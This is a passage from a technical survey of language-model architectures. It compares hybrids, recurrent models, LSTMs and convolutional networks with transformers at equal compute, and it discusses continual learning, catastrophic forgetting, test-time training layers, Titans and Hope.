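where β is now the data exponent of the scaling law. More expressive designs have a smaller ε and so a smaller B, with the exponent unchanged, which matches the measurements.

For this explanation to work, though, transformers would have to need far more examples to learn the skills they can't express. If hybrids can express every skill and transformers can't express 10% of them, a transformer would have to need almost 50 times as many examples for each of those skills to produce the measured difference in B. If only 1% were inexpressible, the factor would be in the hundreds of thousands. Few passages of ordinary text seem to need long state tracking, so the explanation works only if shorter or less obvious forms of state tracking are common.

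One of Merrill and colleagues' experiments also counts against their theory. They trained hybrids with and without the setting that permits swaps. The setting made an enormous difference on the small state-tracking tasks but almost no difference on language. At a billion parameters, the average prediction error was 0.669 bits per byte with the setting and 0.667 without it. They acknowledge that another property of Gated DeltaNet may explain the gains, although it is an open question whether the layer has extra expressive power even without the setting. The Mamba-2 result fits their theory better. Mamba-2 is provably no more expressive than TC0, and a hybrid built with it had an error of 0.698, worse than the transformer's 0.682.

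Gated DeltaNet, with or without the swap setting, can correct an entry instead of adding new values on top of it, while Mamba-2 can't. This difference could explain much of this pattern.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax gave up large hybrids despite having more experience with them than most. Its M1 model, which MiniMax (2025) describes as the first open large-scale hybrid reasoning model, had 456 billion parameters and used a simple form of linear attention in seven of every eight layers. M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers.

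MiniMax explained the decision in a post that month. Its earlier hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale they had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require chaining several facts. The team devised measurements that exposed the problem, then improved the hybrid until it did well on them, but could not tell whether they would still predict performance in a bigger model. The software was also immature. Recurrent memories are sensitive to rounding, and it was hard to reuse the stored state across requests that begin with the same text, which are routine for coding agents.

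The technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), gives no figures for the linear-attention models. It compares full attention with a different hybrid, in which some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. That hybrid matched full attention on MMLU (85.6 against 85.5) and on two recall tests at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens it scored 72 on one of those tests, against 90 for full attention. MiniMax had switched to this hybrid partway through pretraining, and its post says that attention heads for long-range lookup had already formed by then and could hardly be moved. The result may not hold for a hybrid trained from scratch, which might have learned to put those heads in the layers with full attention.

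The linear layers in M1 could only add and fade, like Mamba-2, and attention was scarcer than in most later hybrids. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, the developer who blogs as tscholak (2025), whose own team builds hybrids, rejects the popular conclusion that MiniMax had shown efficient attention to be a dead end, and seems right to do so. MiniMax's warning about evaluation is harder to dismiss, because Olmo Hybrid later showed something similar. After training on long written reasoning, it scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (80.5 to 74.9) but lower on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition (55.2 to 57.6). After the final stage of post-training, the gap on that test was 10.2 to 20.4. The gains from pretraining clearly did not carry over to everything, though the architecture may not be the cause. Merrill and colleagues point to training data chosen for the older model and to rounding errors that build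 up in the recurrent state.

MiniMax has since found a way to reduce computation without returning to recurrence. Its M3 model stores every token, but each query attends to only a few selected groups of them. SemiAnalysis reports that in tests on a 109-billion-parameter model, this method performed on par with full attention and needed 28 times less attention computation per token at a context length of a million tokens.

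### Letting a search choose the layers

People chose all the ratios above, and nearly all of them are regular. An automated search can consider a different layer at every position.

Google's Evolved Transformer (2019) came from an evolutionary search that started with the ordinary transformer, changed its parts at random and kept the variants that translated best. The resulting design added parallel branches and convolutions, which combine neighbouring tokens. With 7 million parameters, it beat a transformer of the same size by 0.7 points on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and a larger version matched the original "big" transformer with 38% fewer parameters. The design never became standard. In 2021, Google researchers retested dozens of published modifications, including this one, in a single codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance.

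Brainformer (2023), also from Google, searched for a more complicated unit to repeat. The search produced an irregular sequence of attention, ordinary feed-forward and mixture-of-experts layers. With 8 billion active parameters, the resulting model converged twice as fast in training as a comparable earlier model and ran each step five times faster. The search also changed the experts and the layer sizes, so these gains can't be attributed to the irregular order alone. The model still repeated a single unit, though a longer one.

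Nvidia's Puzzle (2024) starts from a finished transformer. It trains smaller substitutes to imitate each layer of Llama 70B, such as attention with fewer stored heads or a narrower feed-forward step, and also considers removing these parts entirely. It scores each option by how much it harms the model, then solves an optimisation problem to find the best combination that fits given limits on memory and time. The resulting 51-billion-parameter model is very uneven, and some layers have no attention. It runs 2.17 times as fast as the original and keeps 98.4% of its accuracy. Nvidia later used the method to shrink a 405-billion-parameter Llama to 253 billion, so the speed gain holds at larger scale. But this doesn't show that an uneven stack would have learned more, because Puzzle only finds which parts a model trained with uniform layers can spare.

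STAR (2024), from Liquid AI, uses an evolutionary search to build whole stacks from attention, recurrent layers, convolutions and other parts, and can optimise for several goals at once. In tests on small models, its designs needed up to 90% less memory for past tokens than transformers and up to 37% less than regular hybrids, at similar or better quality. Liquid AI ran another search for LFM2, its 2025 family of models for phones and laptops, this time measuring speed on the actual devices. That search produced a simpler design. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has ten layers of short convolutions and six of attention, with no long-term recurrent memory.

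AI agents have begun to run such searches by editing code. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) builds on a prototype by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a language model edits a training program, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the loss on held-out text falls. An agent can try ideas that no one listed in advance, but short runs favour designs that learn quickly at the start. The looped model Loopie overtook its ordinary counterpart only after 600 billion tokens, so an agent using five-minute runs would have rejected it.

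Architecture searches tend to choose irregular stacks when they are allowed to and the goal includes speed or memory. There is little evidence that irregularity makes a large model more capable. The biggest open hybrid, Kimi K3, has a regular stack. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that it uses full attention at every fourth layer, plus one more full-attention layer at the end.

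### Ability or cost

Kimi K3 shows how much memory a hybrid can save, which would give developers a reason to use one even if mixing did nothing for ability. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens. SGLang, which develops software for running language models, calculates that K3 stores 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used attention. For a million tokens, K3 therefore needs 27 gigabytes instead of 105, plus a small fixed amount for the recurrent layers. Kimi (2026) also reports that K3 uses training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but that figure also reflects changes to the experts, the residual connections and the training data. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts the recurrent layers among the model's efficiency measures.

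Savings can also shrink in practice. Merrill and colleagues estimate that generating long answers for reinforcement learning would take 40% fewer GPU-hours with Olmo Hybrid than with Olmo 3, but only 20% fewer with the slower setting the hybrid needed for reliable results.

The strongest evidence that mixing blocks adds ability is theoretical. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that a hybrid can solve some tasks with a shorter chain of thought than a transformer needs. A transformer can still do these tasks by writing more, so even this advantage is partly one of efficiency.

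The large hybrids also weren't built to use their main theoretical advantage. Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear all leave out the setting that lets Gated DeltaNet perform swaps, so their developers probably didn't mix layers mainly to get past the limit on state tracking. Besides lowering cost, these models seem to learn somewhat faster from the same text, and nobody has yet explained why.

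## How transformers compare with other architectures at equal compute

A hybrid changes only some of a transformer's layers. If repeating the attention block held models back, a design with no attention blocks might do better with the same resources. Researchers have compared whole families of architectures since before GPT-3, but their results often disagree, partly because they held different things constant.

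### What a fair comparison holds equal

It is better to compare architectures at equal training compute on the same text than at equal parameter counts, because looped and mixture-of-experts models can use different amounts of compute with the same number of parameters. Comparisons between recurrent models also need equal state sizes, since a larger state can store more. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) therefore gives every recurrent design it compares a state of 262,144 numbers per layer, along with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens.

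Equal tuning is harder to arrange than equal compute. *Linear Attention Architectures* compares Gated DeltaNet with DeltaNet, which lacks the gate that makes old memory contents fade. With AdamW, the usual optimiser, Gated DeltaNet had a loss of 2.856 and DeltaNet had a loss of 2.939. With Muon, the losses were 2.710 and 2.714. A team that tried only AdamW would have concluded that the gate was a clear improvement, but Muon lowers both losses and removes nearly all of the difference.

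The comparison also has to cover several model sizes. If design B always reaches the same loss as design A with half the compute, the saving is a constant offset, and the two designs give parallel lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. If the fraction of compute that B saves grows with the budget, the lines have different slopes. An offset might save a developer a few months, but a difference in slope eventually outweighs any offset.

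### A small-scale winner that loses at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured such a difference between transformers and LSTMs. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network from 1997 that reads a text one token at a time and uses learned gates to decide what to keep in memory. They took 1.9 as the loss that no model can remove and fitted the rest as a function of training compute C:

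$$L_{\text{LSTM}}-1.9=39.7\,C^{-0.067},\qquad L_{\text{transformer}}-1.9=86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

The table applies these formulas. Its last column gives the compute-equivalent gain, which is the LSTM's compute divided by the compute a transformer would need to reach the same loss.

| Compute (operations) | LSTM, loss above 1.9 | Transformer, loss above 1.9 | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
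| 10¹² | 6.23 | 6.60 | 0.54× |
| 10¹⁴ | 4.58 | 4.30 | 2.0× |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 2.80 | 7.1× |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.47 | 1.83 | 26× |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 0.78 | 340× |

At 10¹² operations the LSTM performs better, and the transformer would need almost twice the compute to match it. The lines cross at about 9 × 10¹² operations, and beyond that the transformer's lead keeps growing. But only the middle row lies within the range the experiments covered for both designs, so nobody has observed the crossing.

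Extrapolating a slope is risky, but testing it on models left out of the fit reduces the risk. For each of ten architectures, *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fits a curve to 18 runs at three model sizes and checks it against six runs at a larger size.

### Why LSTMs fell behind

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text just as well but were worse at later ones, as we would expect from a memory of fixed size. The comparison did not match the models for compute, so we can't infer from it how much extra training an LSTM would need to catch up.

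LSTMs also seem to gain little from stacking. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) trained a ten-layer LSTM to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. Predictions from the first layer were as good as those from the full stack, and the LSTM did worse than a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that one-layer LSTMs beat two-layer ones at every size they tried. Large language models may waste part of their depth, but these LSTMs made little use of layers beyond the first, which may be one reason LSTMs' loss falls more slowly with scale than transformers' does.

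However, the slopes come from very small models. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and all the models processed only 128 tokens at a time. Such short texts probably make the LSTM look better than longer ones would, since it does worst on later tokens. But its training signal went back through only 32 tokens, which may have kept it from learning to use information from further back.

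### Modifications that did not transfer

Many supposed improvements to the transformer disappear when someone else tests them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) retested the Evolved Transformer and other designs at Google in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They compared each design with a 223-million-parameter baseline, keeping either the parameter count or the amount of computation roughly equal where they could. Most of the changes that helped were minor, such as a different activation function, or made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using. To check for mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all said it was correct.

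The team trained nearly every design with the same settings, which favour the baseline because they came from T5, an ordinary transformer. The Universal Transformer, for example, had a loss of 2.40 against the baseline's 2.18 despite using about four times the computation. A result like this shows that a change doesn't automatically help, but it might still help with settings of its own.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications (their count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and measured average accuracy on 12 tests. Three baseline runs that differed only in random seed varied by about 0.2 percentage points, so they treated differences of that size as noise. They also set a stricter threshold because a few of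 the 19 modifications were likely to look good by luck.

Only two modifications passed. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%. HybridNorm, which moves the normalisation steps, gained 0.7 points, but at 3 billion parameters training failed with all three seeds. The Differential Transformer, which subtracts one set of attention weights from another, did not pass. It scored half a point below the baseline, a difference that could be chance, although according to the earlier paper *Differential Transformer* (2024), a version with 6.8 billion parameters should match an ordinary transformer with 11 billion.

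Some of Zhao and colleagues' results also conflict with the depth benchmark of Wang and colleagues, where hyper-connections and attention residuals beat ordinary transformers. In Zhao and colleagues' test, hyper-connections lowered accuracy by 2 points and attention residuals by 6. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design, while Zhao and colleagues used one recipe for all, which could explain much of the disagreement. The two studies may also have implemented attention residuals differently.

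Models with similar loss can still differ greatly in ability. When Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that scores each token separately, loss rose by only 2.4% but accuracy fell by 16 points. For most of the other designs, loss was a better predictor of accuracy.

### Ten architectures at several sizes

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten kinds, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They fitted a line to performance against compute for each kind and compared the slopes. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, followed by the Universal Transformer at 0.50. The slope was 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer and 0.25 for the Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute. Despite its steeper slope, the ordinary transformer was not the best design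 at every size.

In one clear case from their results, testing only small models would have been misleading. The smallest model built from lightweight convolutions had a loss of 2.50, close to the smallest transformer's 2.47. At the largest size, the convolutional model's loss was 1.75 and the transformer's was 1.49, even though the convolutional model used more computation.

But a slope also depends on how researchers enlarge a design. The mixture-of-experts model in this study had a slope of only 0.23, and Tay and colleagues say that they scaled its largest version badly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers grows with compute. The estimated gain is 7× at 10²² operations in one study and 20× at only 10²⁰ in the other, so its size is very uncertain. A new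 architecture could likewise look unpromising until someone learns how to scale it.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

For images, the main alternative to the transformer is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position. The vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) found that vision transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets, a standard convolutional design, to reach the same accuracy. Models that combined the two were slightly better than pure vision transformers at small compute budgets, but this advantage vanished for larger models.

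Later work suggests that the convolutional networks in these comparisons were out of date. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised the design, and the resulting network matched or beat Swin, a leading vision transformer, at similar sizes. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images, using up to 110,000 hours of processor time. After further training on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers with similar compute budgets, and the best was 90.4% accurate. At these scales, attention gave no clear advantage in recognising photographs.

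Results differ for three-dimensional medical scans, where *nnFoundation* (2026) reports that larger transformers performed substantially better but larger convolutional networks did not consistently improve. The developers kept a small convolutional network and a large transformer because each did better on different tasks. How much performance improves with scale therefore seems to depend on the data and the task as well as the architecture.

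### Recurrent language models since Mamba

Newer recurrent models compare much better with transformers than the LSTM did. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared purely recurrent models with a transformer, all with 8 billion parameters and the same training settings. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba and Mamba-2 matched or beat the transformer on many language tests but did worse on MMLU. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 had nearly caught up on MMLU and had a higher average score than the transformer.

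An average like this can hide a weakness in exact recall. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) examines why retrieval fails when an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model has to find a number in a phonebook of 150 entries. A richer state may fix such failures. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) gives Mamba-2 a state based on the squared product of query and key, and reports accuracy equal to that of ordinary attention while memory stays constant.

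The most thorough comparison favours the xLSTM, a modern recurrent relative of the LSTM that can process many tokens in parallel during training. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) made 380 training runs with xLSTMs and 292 with transformers, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM had the lower loss for a given amount of compute across a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

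The researchers' explanation is that an xLSTM's recurrence takes less compute than attention, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. When they chose the best model size for each budget, the two architectures fell close to a single line relating loss to size. This means an xLSTM performs about as well as a transformer of the same size but takes less compute to train.

If so, the xLSTM's advantage should grow with text length and, at a fixed length, shrink as models get wider. By Kaplan and colleagues' operation counts, comparing tokens adds about a third to the computation of a transformer of width 2,048 on texts of 8,192 tokens, the length used in most of these runs. At width 8,192, it would add only about a twelfth. Beck and colleagues did find that the advantage grew with text length.

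The comparison favours the xLSTM in a few ways. Both designs used a training recipe developed for the xLSTM, and several of the researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTMs. The transformers were Llama 2-style models, without the mixture-of-experts layers or the forms of attention that need less compute, both common in current models. The study also measured only loss, so it can't show whether the xLSTM has the same trouble with exact recall as other recurrent models. Still, it is good evidence that a model without attention can scale about as well as an ordinary transformer on average loss.

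### Dividing progress between architecture, data and training

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of overall progress in language models, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions, architectural or otherwise, account for this progress.

They began by removing innovations one at a time from a small transformer. Most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7× relative to the LSTM, but the actual saving from all the changes together was 7.9×. They then extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² operations, using the measured slopes, a formula for balancing model size against data, and published estimates for mixture-of-experts.

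| Change | Saving in compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes, including experts | 2.6× | 12% |

The savings multiply to about 3,360×, so each one's share is measured on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be as low as 20×. Most of the apparent steady progress may therefore come from developers using more and more compute with an architecture that already used it more efficiently.

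The exact numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations and doubts that the slopes hold at five orders of magnitude more compute. In their own check, Gundlach and colleagues found that making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, would put the total saving anywhere from 485× to 35,860×.

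The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers trained with growing budgets appear to become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, assuming that the gain from experts doesn't grow with scale.

Data accounts for more of the progress since 2019 than architecture does. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using different combinations of model recipes and text collections from different years. At 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while moving from GPT-2's recipe to OLMo 2's reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The recipe includes the optimiser and training schedule as well as the architecture, so architecture alone probably contributed less than 3.7. Beren Millidge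 had also argued that data mattered more in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), while noting that large laboratories had begun to make bigger architectural changes.

These results are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' because GPT-2 and OLMo 2 are both transformers. If the extrapolation is right, the big architectural gain had already happened by 2019. Patel and Han also warn that small experiments underestimate the value of changes that mainly keep very large training runs from failing.

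### The hardware lottery

The transformer may have succeeded because it suits the available chips. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea succeeds because it fits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Graphics processors are fastest when multiplying large matrices in parallel, which suits transformers. An original LSTM has to read a text in order, which leaves much of the chip idle.

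Hooker also argues that specialised chips make it more expensive to try anything else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that hardware designed for transformers will hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps. Text diffusion is an awkward example because its models usually consist of transformer blocks too. Algorithms can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would create demand for those chips.

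Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM by counting arithmetic operations, so slow running didn't count against the LSTM. The LSTM still needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's suitability for parallel chips can't directly explain this gap.

Speed could indirectly explain some of the gap, because a design that runs fast attracts more researchers to refine it. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and accept that better settings might narrow the gap. This has happened with convolutional networks, which appeared to have lost to transformers until researchers updated them.

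The success of Mamba and the xLSTM suggests that good language models can be built without attention. But their developers redesigned recurrence to run in parallel on the same chips that transformers use. We can therefore learn little from these comparisons about designs that run badly on current hardware, because hardly anyone can afford to train those at scale.

Small-scale tests can also miss designs that start out worse than the transformer but improve faster with compute. Suppose a new architecture needs ten times as much compute as a transformer to perform equally well at 10¹⁸ operations, but gains on it as quickly as the transformer gained on the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' fits. It would catch up at about 4 × 10²¹ operations, nearly 4,000 times the budget of the original test. To discover this, a laboratory would have to keep scaling up the new architecture through several rounds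 while it was still behind.

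## Learning after training ends

Every comparison so far has used models with fixed weights, because that is how people use them. Developers train a model, then run the same weights for every user. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes such models as "trained once and frozen". A person who struggles with a problem on Monday is usually better at it on Tuesday, but a language model still has the same weights. Some critics regard this as the decisive gap between transformers and general intelligence.

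*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a transformer after training to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but forms no lasting new ones. The transformer can use what its feed-forward weights stored during training and what is in its context window, the text it can currently attend to, but nothing passes from the window into the weights.

### Learning from the prompt

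A model can still learn a good deal within one text. A large model can often handle a new case of an invented task after seeing a few examples, an ability called in-context learning. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that attention is mathematically equivalent to a simple learning algorithm.

Treat each key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ in the text as a training example, and look for a matrix $W$ that turns keys into values with a small squared error $\sum_i\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2$. Starting from $W=0$, one gradient step with a learning rate of ½ gives $W=\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}$. Applying this matrix to a query $q$ gives

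$$Wq=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$$

which is attention without the softmax. Ordinary attention corresponds to a learner that fits no matrix at all. It keeps every example and, for each query, returns the vector $m$ that minimises $\sum_i w_i\lVert v_i-m\rVert^2$, where the $w_i$ are the softmax weights. The minimum is the weighted average of the values. With weights of 0.88 and 0.12, an error on the first value counts about seven times as much as an error on the second, so the answer lies close to the first.

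This explains how one layer can adapt to new examples while its weights stay fixed, but not which tasks a stack of layers can learn. Those fixed weights include the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, so pretraining determines which features of a new example a layer can compare. The model loses whatever it has learned this way once the text leaves the context window.

### Notes, retrieval and retraining

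The usual workaround is to keep text outside the model. A program saves notes, searches them when a new question arrives, and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. *Select-TTT* (2026) notes that such systems typically choose what to read by its similarity to the question. A million tokens of English take up only roughly four megabytes of storage.

Notes suit facts better than skills. A model with notes on a new programming language must reread them every session, and it can use them only as well as its fixed weights allow. A search can also miss a useful note that shares little wording with the question.

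Developers can also train a new model on an expanded dataset. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works well but costs too much to do often. The new model also won't have what the old one learned while working for one company, unless that company's data goes into the training run.

### Why continued training causes forgetting

Why not just keep training the deployed model on whatever it encounters? The trouble is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. A single matrix is enough to show how this happens. Suppose $W$ already gives the right output for an old input $a$, and training corrects its output for a new input $b$ of length 1, whose target is $v$. The corrected matrix is $W+(v-Wb)b^{\top}$, and its output for the old input is now

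$$Wa+(a\cdot b)\,(v-Wb)$$

The old answer shifts in proportion to the overlap between $a$ and $b$. With an overlap of 0.1, ten corrections of the same size and direction shift the old answer as far as a single correction shifts the new answer. This does little lasting harm during pretraining, because the developers shuffle the data and similar old examples soon reappear and correct the shift. When the new text contains none of the old material, the shift goes uncorrected.

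According to *MSSR* (2026), the most practical remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. One alternative protects important weights from change, but it requires a reliable estimate of importance for billions of them. Another keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's, which takes extra computation during training and more storage. People who adapt someone else's model often have no access to its original training data, which makes replay harder to use.

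In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different groups of weights in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters to find where forgetting happens. Much of it was in the output matrix, in the rows for tokens that rarely appear in the new text. This may be because every training step slightly lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next. For an absent token, this push is tiny but always in the same direction, and common optimisers enlarge small, steady gradients.

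A one-line change to the optimiser removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, without harming learning of the new material. An eighth setting was unstable. Combined with replay, the change removed 80% of the forgetting in a Qwen model that was learning Korean. Repairing the affected rows after training recovered less than 5%. So a large share of the forgetting in these experiments arose outside the repeated blocks. These percentages apply to text that leaves much of the vocabulary unused, as a new language does.

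### Test-time training layers

Another approach builds learning into the forward pass. The test-time training (TTT) layer of Sun and colleagues replaces attention with a small inner model $f$, whose weights $W$ change as the layer reads. For each token vector $x_t$, the layer takes a gradient step:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell(W_{t-1};x_t),\qquad \ell(W;x_t)=\lVert f(\theta_Kx_t;W)-\theta_Vx_t\rVert^2$$

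The matrices $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ produce a key and a value, and a third matrix produces the query that reads the memory. Ordinary training sets these three matrices, and they stay fixed when the model is used. Only $W$ changes, storing the link between keys and values in the current text. It resets to the same initial weights for the next text.

If $f$ is a plain matrix, the gradient step becomes $W_t=W_{t-1}+2\eta(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t)k_t^{\top}$. This is the Gated DeltaNet update with β = 2η and no fading. The recurrent layers in hybrids such as Qwen3.5 therefore already take a small learning step at every token. TTT also allows a richer inner model, such as a two-layer network.

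Sun and colleagues trained models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. On texts of 2,000 tokens, the version with a linear inner model did about as well as a transformer and Mamba for the same compute. On longer texts, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while the TTT models and the transformer kept improving up to 32,000. The two-layer inner model made the best use of long texts but was slow, because moving its larger memory in and out of the processor takes time.

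Updating the weights after every 16 tokens, instead of computing all the gradients from the initial weights, lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35 in the smallest model. That was the largest gain from any single change, which suggests that taking many successive learning steps matters.

Later versions need less new architecture. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that earlier TTT layers replaced attention, so using them meant pretraining a model from scratch. Its method instead updates the second matrix of the feed-forward steps that a pretrained transformer already has. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) updates the same matrix but changes the prediction target to the same layer's vector for the next token. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) lets layers share one memory and reports better language modelling with the same amount of memory or less.

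*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) trains the model on the text in its context window by ordinary next-token prediction. An earlier training stage finds initial weights that make this work well. The model's loss stayed lower than that of full attention by a constant margin as texts grew to 128,000 tokens, and at that length the model ran 2.7 times as fast.

### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add two terms to the TTT update. With $M$ as the weights of a small memory network and the same kind of loss, the rule is

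$$M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t,\qquad S_t=\eta_tS_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};x_t)$$

A large gradient, called surprise, means the memory predicted the value badly. The term $\eta_tS_{t-1}$ carries surprise forward, so the memory also records what follows an unexpected event. If η is 0.9, a surprising token keeps changing the memory at 90%, 81% and 73% of its original strength over the next three tokens. The factor $1-\alpha_t$ makes old contents fade. At a constant α of 0.01, about 37% of them remain after 100 tokens. The layer computes α, η and θ from each token, so it can keep some passages and clear the memory when the subject changes.

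Most versions of Titans combine this memory with attention over a window of recent tokens. At 760 million parameters, the best versions averaged 52.5 on eight language tests, compared with 48.6 for a transformer and 51.4 for a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet. One version found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens 97% of the time, and the memory alone found it 80% of the time. Mamba-2 never found it, and a TTT model almost never did. Removing fading from the memory lowered accuracy on a set of long-text tests from 93% to 86%.

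A fine-tuned Titans model also beat GPT-4 at reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents. But GPT-4 had no training on that test, so the result is only weak evidence about the architecture.

Results from other groups have been mixed. *Titans Revisited* (2025) had to rebuild the model without the original code or a full description of its design. The rebuilt version did not always beat standard designs, although the memory itself helped. *On Memory* (2025) tested ways of adding memory to models that predict images, and found that Titans did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality. A possible reason is that training through the memory's own gradient steps requires gradients of gradients, which developers usually cut short to save computation.

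Storing information is also easier than retrieving it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gave a very small Titans model 10 to 50 facts. The model fitted all of them, but when completing a fact freely it was right only 0% to 40% of the time. An outside store that looked up each fact by an exact key was always right. The facts in the model share the same weights, so the overlap that causes forgetting in ordinary training probably causes these recall errors too.

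*Titan-Llama* (2026) adds such a memory to a pretrained Llama model. To test how much the memory helped, the researchers restricted the later attention layers to nearby tokens, so that only the memory could supply earlier parts of a document. The memory raised accuracy from 26.8% to 35.2% on questions about long stories and articles and from 15.8% to 32.3% on medical records. Both scores were still below those with full attention, and the memory could not reliably retrieve specific items from earlier segments.

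### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* starts from how often each part of a model changes. In a transformer, attention's store of keys and values changes at every token, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues fill in the range between these extremes with a chain of feed-forward networks that update at different rates. Network $\ell$ has weights $\theta_\ell$ and updates once every $C_\ell$ tokens, using the gradients collected since its last update:

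$$\theta_\ell\;\leftarrow\;\theta_\ell-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last }C_\ell\text{ tokens}}\eta_t\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_\ell;x_t)$$

In a text of 16,384 tokens, a network with $C_\ell=512$ updates 32 times and one with $C_\ell=4{,}096$ updates four times. The faster network holds recent details, while the slower one holds what has mattered over a longer stretch. If an update erases something from one network, another may still have it.

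Their model, Hope, puts this chain after a modified Titans layer. In Titans, fixed matrices produce the keys and values. In Hope, small memories produce them, along with the learning rate and the rate of fading, and all of these memories change during reading by the rule

$$M_t=M_{t-1}\big(\alpha_tI-\eta_tk_tk_t^{\top}\big)-\eta_t\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};k_t,\hat v_t)$$

The expression in brackets fades the whole memory and further weakens whatever the memory holds under the current key. The last term writes the new association. Its target $\hat v_t$ comes from the memory, so the layer adjusts how it learns as well as what it stores.

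The table gives results for models that Behrouz and colleagues trained from scratch. Here Titans and Hope have no attention.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight language tests, 760M parameters | 50.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Average of eight language tests, 1.3B parameters | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Finding one number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
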